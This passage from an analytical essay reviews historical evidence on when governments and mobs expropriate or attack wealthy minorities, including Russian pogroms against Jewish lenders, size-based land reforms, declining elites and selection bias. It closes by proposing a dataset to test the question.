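Towns that had been medieval ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as other towns between 1850 and 1950, and half as prone between 1950 and 1995. Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on overseas trade long before, so Jha credits the customs and organizations that the trade had left behind. Towns that became ports because they had a sheltered natural harbor were just as peaceful, which suggests that merchants had not simply chosen tolerant towns. Ports that silted up and lost their shipping also stayed peaceful. The finding covers only riots, and a town without riots can still tax a minority heavily.

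### Creditors in the Russian Empire

Jewish lenders and grain traders did useful work, but mobs still attacked them in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the Russian Empire confined most of its Jews. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, divided the region into squares half a degree across and recorded when each had pogroms (mob attacks on Jews) from 1800 to 1927. A square had an average 0.5% chance of a pogrom in any year. During political turmoil, such as a revolution or defeat in a war, a local crop failure raised that chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices across the region raised it by 3.8 points. In calm times neither made pogroms more likely, and the great famine of 1891 caused none.

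The danger also depended on who did the lending and trading. When a crop failure and high prices coincided with turmoil, the chance of a pogrom was zero where Jews had the smallest role in these occupations and 12.5% where they did all the lending and grain trading. Grosfeld and colleagues explain that a lender would normally let a farmer pay late after a bad harvest, since both expected to do business again. When nobody knew who would be in power next year, a promise to pay later was worth little, so the lender demanded immediate payment. Salib and Goldstein's trading model has a similar weakness, because peace in it depends on both sides valuing future deals.

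Grosfeld and her colleagues had no natural experiment that determined where Jews became lenders. If Jews had gone into lending mainly where their neighbors already hated them, the figures would exaggerate the danger of the occupation. The researchers tested for this with records of violence before 1800 and concluded that it was unlikely.

In October 1905 Tsar Nicholas II gave in to a revolution and promised his subjects civil rights. Many supporters of the old order blamed Jews, and more than 250 pogroms followed within about a month. In *Violent Backlash to Political Reform*, Castañeda Dower, Gehlbach and colleagues (2025) studied 1,370 settlements in the region and found that the chance of a pogrom rose less where Jews were a larger part of the population. Where the Jewish share was about 26 percentage points higher, the rise was smaller by more than a third of the average chance of a pogrom.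 The researchers think attackers avoided groups large enough to do them serious harm in a fight.

This supports the pessimists' claim that weakness attracts attack, but it is weak evidence about tiny groups, because the census generally listed a religious group separately only if it made up at least 10% of a settlement. Before October 1905, by contrast, a larger Jewish share was associated with slightly more pogroms.

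The two Russian studies together suggest that Jews were most exposed where they were few but controlled local credit and trade. This fits Powell's model of war. Neither study measured wealth, though, and a trader could dominate a small town's grain market and still be poor.

### Taking the largest holdings first

When governments take property from the rich in general, they usually start with the largest holdings, as the optimists would expect. Japan's land reform after the Second World War let most landlords who lived near their land keep about one hectare of what they rented to tenants. Taiwan's limit in 1953 was about three hectares of average rice land. In 1969 India nationalized 14 banks that each held at least 500 million rupees in deposits, and left smaller ones private.

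Exempting small owners saves a government the cost of dealing with each of them and keeps it from making as many enemies. Suppose 1,000 landlords own 100 hectares each, and 100,000 families own one hectare each. Both groups own the same amount of land, but taking it from the landlords angers 1,000 owners instead of 100,000.

An exemption for smaller owners may not last. Egypt limited landowners to 200 feddans (about 84 hectares) in 1952, 100 in 1961 and 50 in 1969. Someone with 80 feddans was safe under the first two limits but lost 30 under the third. Hungary's communist government nationalized firms with more than 100 workers in March 1948 and those with more than ten in December 1949.

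Limiting a confiscation to the largest owners also reassures the smaller ones. In 1928 Soviet officials in Kazakhstan complained of rumors that livestock would be confiscated. According to *Diabolus ex Machina* (2026), they announced that the confiscation would affect only the largest owners, who had herds in the thousands and were hostile to Soviet rule. Within a few years the state had forced small herders into collective farms too, and about 1.5 million people died in the famine that followed. In Diermeier's voting model, small owners foresee a second round like this and defend the rich. The Kazakh herders may not have foreseen it, and they had no vote on it.

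These exemptions depend on the size of each owner's holding, not on the share of wealth that a group owns. Tanzania and Uganda had similar Asian minorities but chose whose property to take in different ways. In 1971 Tanzania nationalized rented buildings worth more than 100,000 shillings, most of which belonged to Asians. This spared people who owned little, such as a family with only the house it lived in. A year later Uganda chose its targets by ancestry, so owning little was no protection, and poor Asian shopkeepers lost their shops along with the rich.

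### Elites that declined and kept their estates

Some groups kept very large holdings after losing the power to defend them. Germany's ruling princes gave up their thrones in 1918, and in 1926 the parties of the left forced a referendum on taking their property without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted in favor and only about 600,000 against. But the proposal needed the support of half of all eligible voters, about 20 million people, so the princes kept their property.

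In 1945 the authorities in Soviet-occupied eastern Germany took every estate of more than 100 hectares without payment, about 7,000 in all. Landowners in the western zones mostly kept theirs. Both groups' share of the economy had been shrinking for generations as industry grew, so that decline can't explain why only the eastern landowners were expropriated. The obvious difference between the two groups was that they were under different occupying powers.

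Britain's aristocrats declined more slowly. A few thousand families owned most of the country's land in the 1870s. They have since lost control of Parliament, and inheritance taxes, which reached 80% on the largest estates after the Second World War, forced many of them to sell. Yet no government seized their estates as a class, and some families are still very rich. Their falling share may have made them less tempting targets. They also lived under the same property law as the bankers and manufacturers who overtook them. Many of these newly rich people had bought estates of their own and would have disliked a precedent for seizing land.

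### Groups that nobody robbed

Lists of expropriated minorities leave out the groups that kept their property, so a historian who relies on them will overestimate the risk to small, rich minorities. India's Parsis numbered fewer than 60,000 in 2011, in a country of 1.2 billion, and include some of its richest industrial families. The state has nationalized a few of their companies, such as the Tata family's airline in 1953, but it has never seized property because its owners were Parsi.

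Poor victims are also easier to overlook. Suppose there are 100 rich minorities and 100 poor ones, and governments rob ten of each. If historians record all ten robberies of rich minorities but only two of poor ones, rich minorities will seem five times as likely to be robbed, although the true risk is the same.

The statistical studies have a milder form of this problem. Becker and Pascali point out that records of medieval Jewish communities are probably fuller for times of attack. A community that lent money in peace for eighty years may have left little trace, which would make lending look more dangerous than it was. Becker and Pascali dealt with this partly by using each city's reliance on trade, taken from a general history of German cities, to predict where Jews would have lent money.

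### Hatred and gain

Many people would say that hatred or doctrine drove these takings, and that calculations of gain and loss explain little. Nazi Germany is the best evidence. Companies dismissed Christians who had one Jewish grandparent, at great cost to themselves, and the state murdered people after taking everything they had. Someone who wants to destroy a group will take its property however little it is worth. Anderson and colleagues try to explain why bad harvests turned medieval hatred of Jews into persecution in some places and not in others, but not the hatred itself.

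But a hateful government needs helpers, and some may join because they hope to gain. A German clerk who cared little about Nazi doctrine could still want his Jewish manager's job. Castañeda Dower and colleagues found political motives behind nearly all of the Russian pogroms in their main source, typically mixed with a wish to loot. The German and Russian studies both found that violence was less common where Jews had no important role in lending or trade, which suggests that hatred of Jews wasn't the only cause. This doesn't prove that the attackers hoped to profit, since people may simply resent those they owe money to.

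### Data that could decide the question

None of these studies measured each group's share of total wealth. Grosfeld and colleagues' published data come close, since they record pogroms and each ethnic group's occupations across the Russian Empire, but they don't include who owned what.

A better dataset would use old censuses to list every minority in several countries before anyone looked up what happened to each one. For each five-year period, it would record the group's shares of population and wealth, the size of a typical member's holding, the group's allies, and how easily others could do its members' work. It would also include every taking, from special taxes to total confiscation, with the fraction of property lost and any compensation paid.

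Even then, a simple comparison of rich and poor groups could mislead. A group that expects the government to take its property may hide its wealth, send it abroad or never build it up, so the danger may itself explain its small share. The best evidence would come from groups whose share fell only because others suddenly grew richer, for example when the world price rose for a crop that only the majority grew. Optimists would expect governments to then take less from these groups than from similar groups elsewhere, while pessimists would expect them to take more.

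Prosperity may also make the majority less violent, as the weather study suggests. Researchers would therefore need to study some booms that enriched a ruler or a small elite but left most people as poor as before, as a new mine might.

Takings are rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose they normally occur in 2% of five-year periods, and a smaller share of wealth halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 periods each for groups with larger and smaller shares. That means following about 230 groups for a century, and they would need more data if neighboring governments tend to expropriate at the same time.
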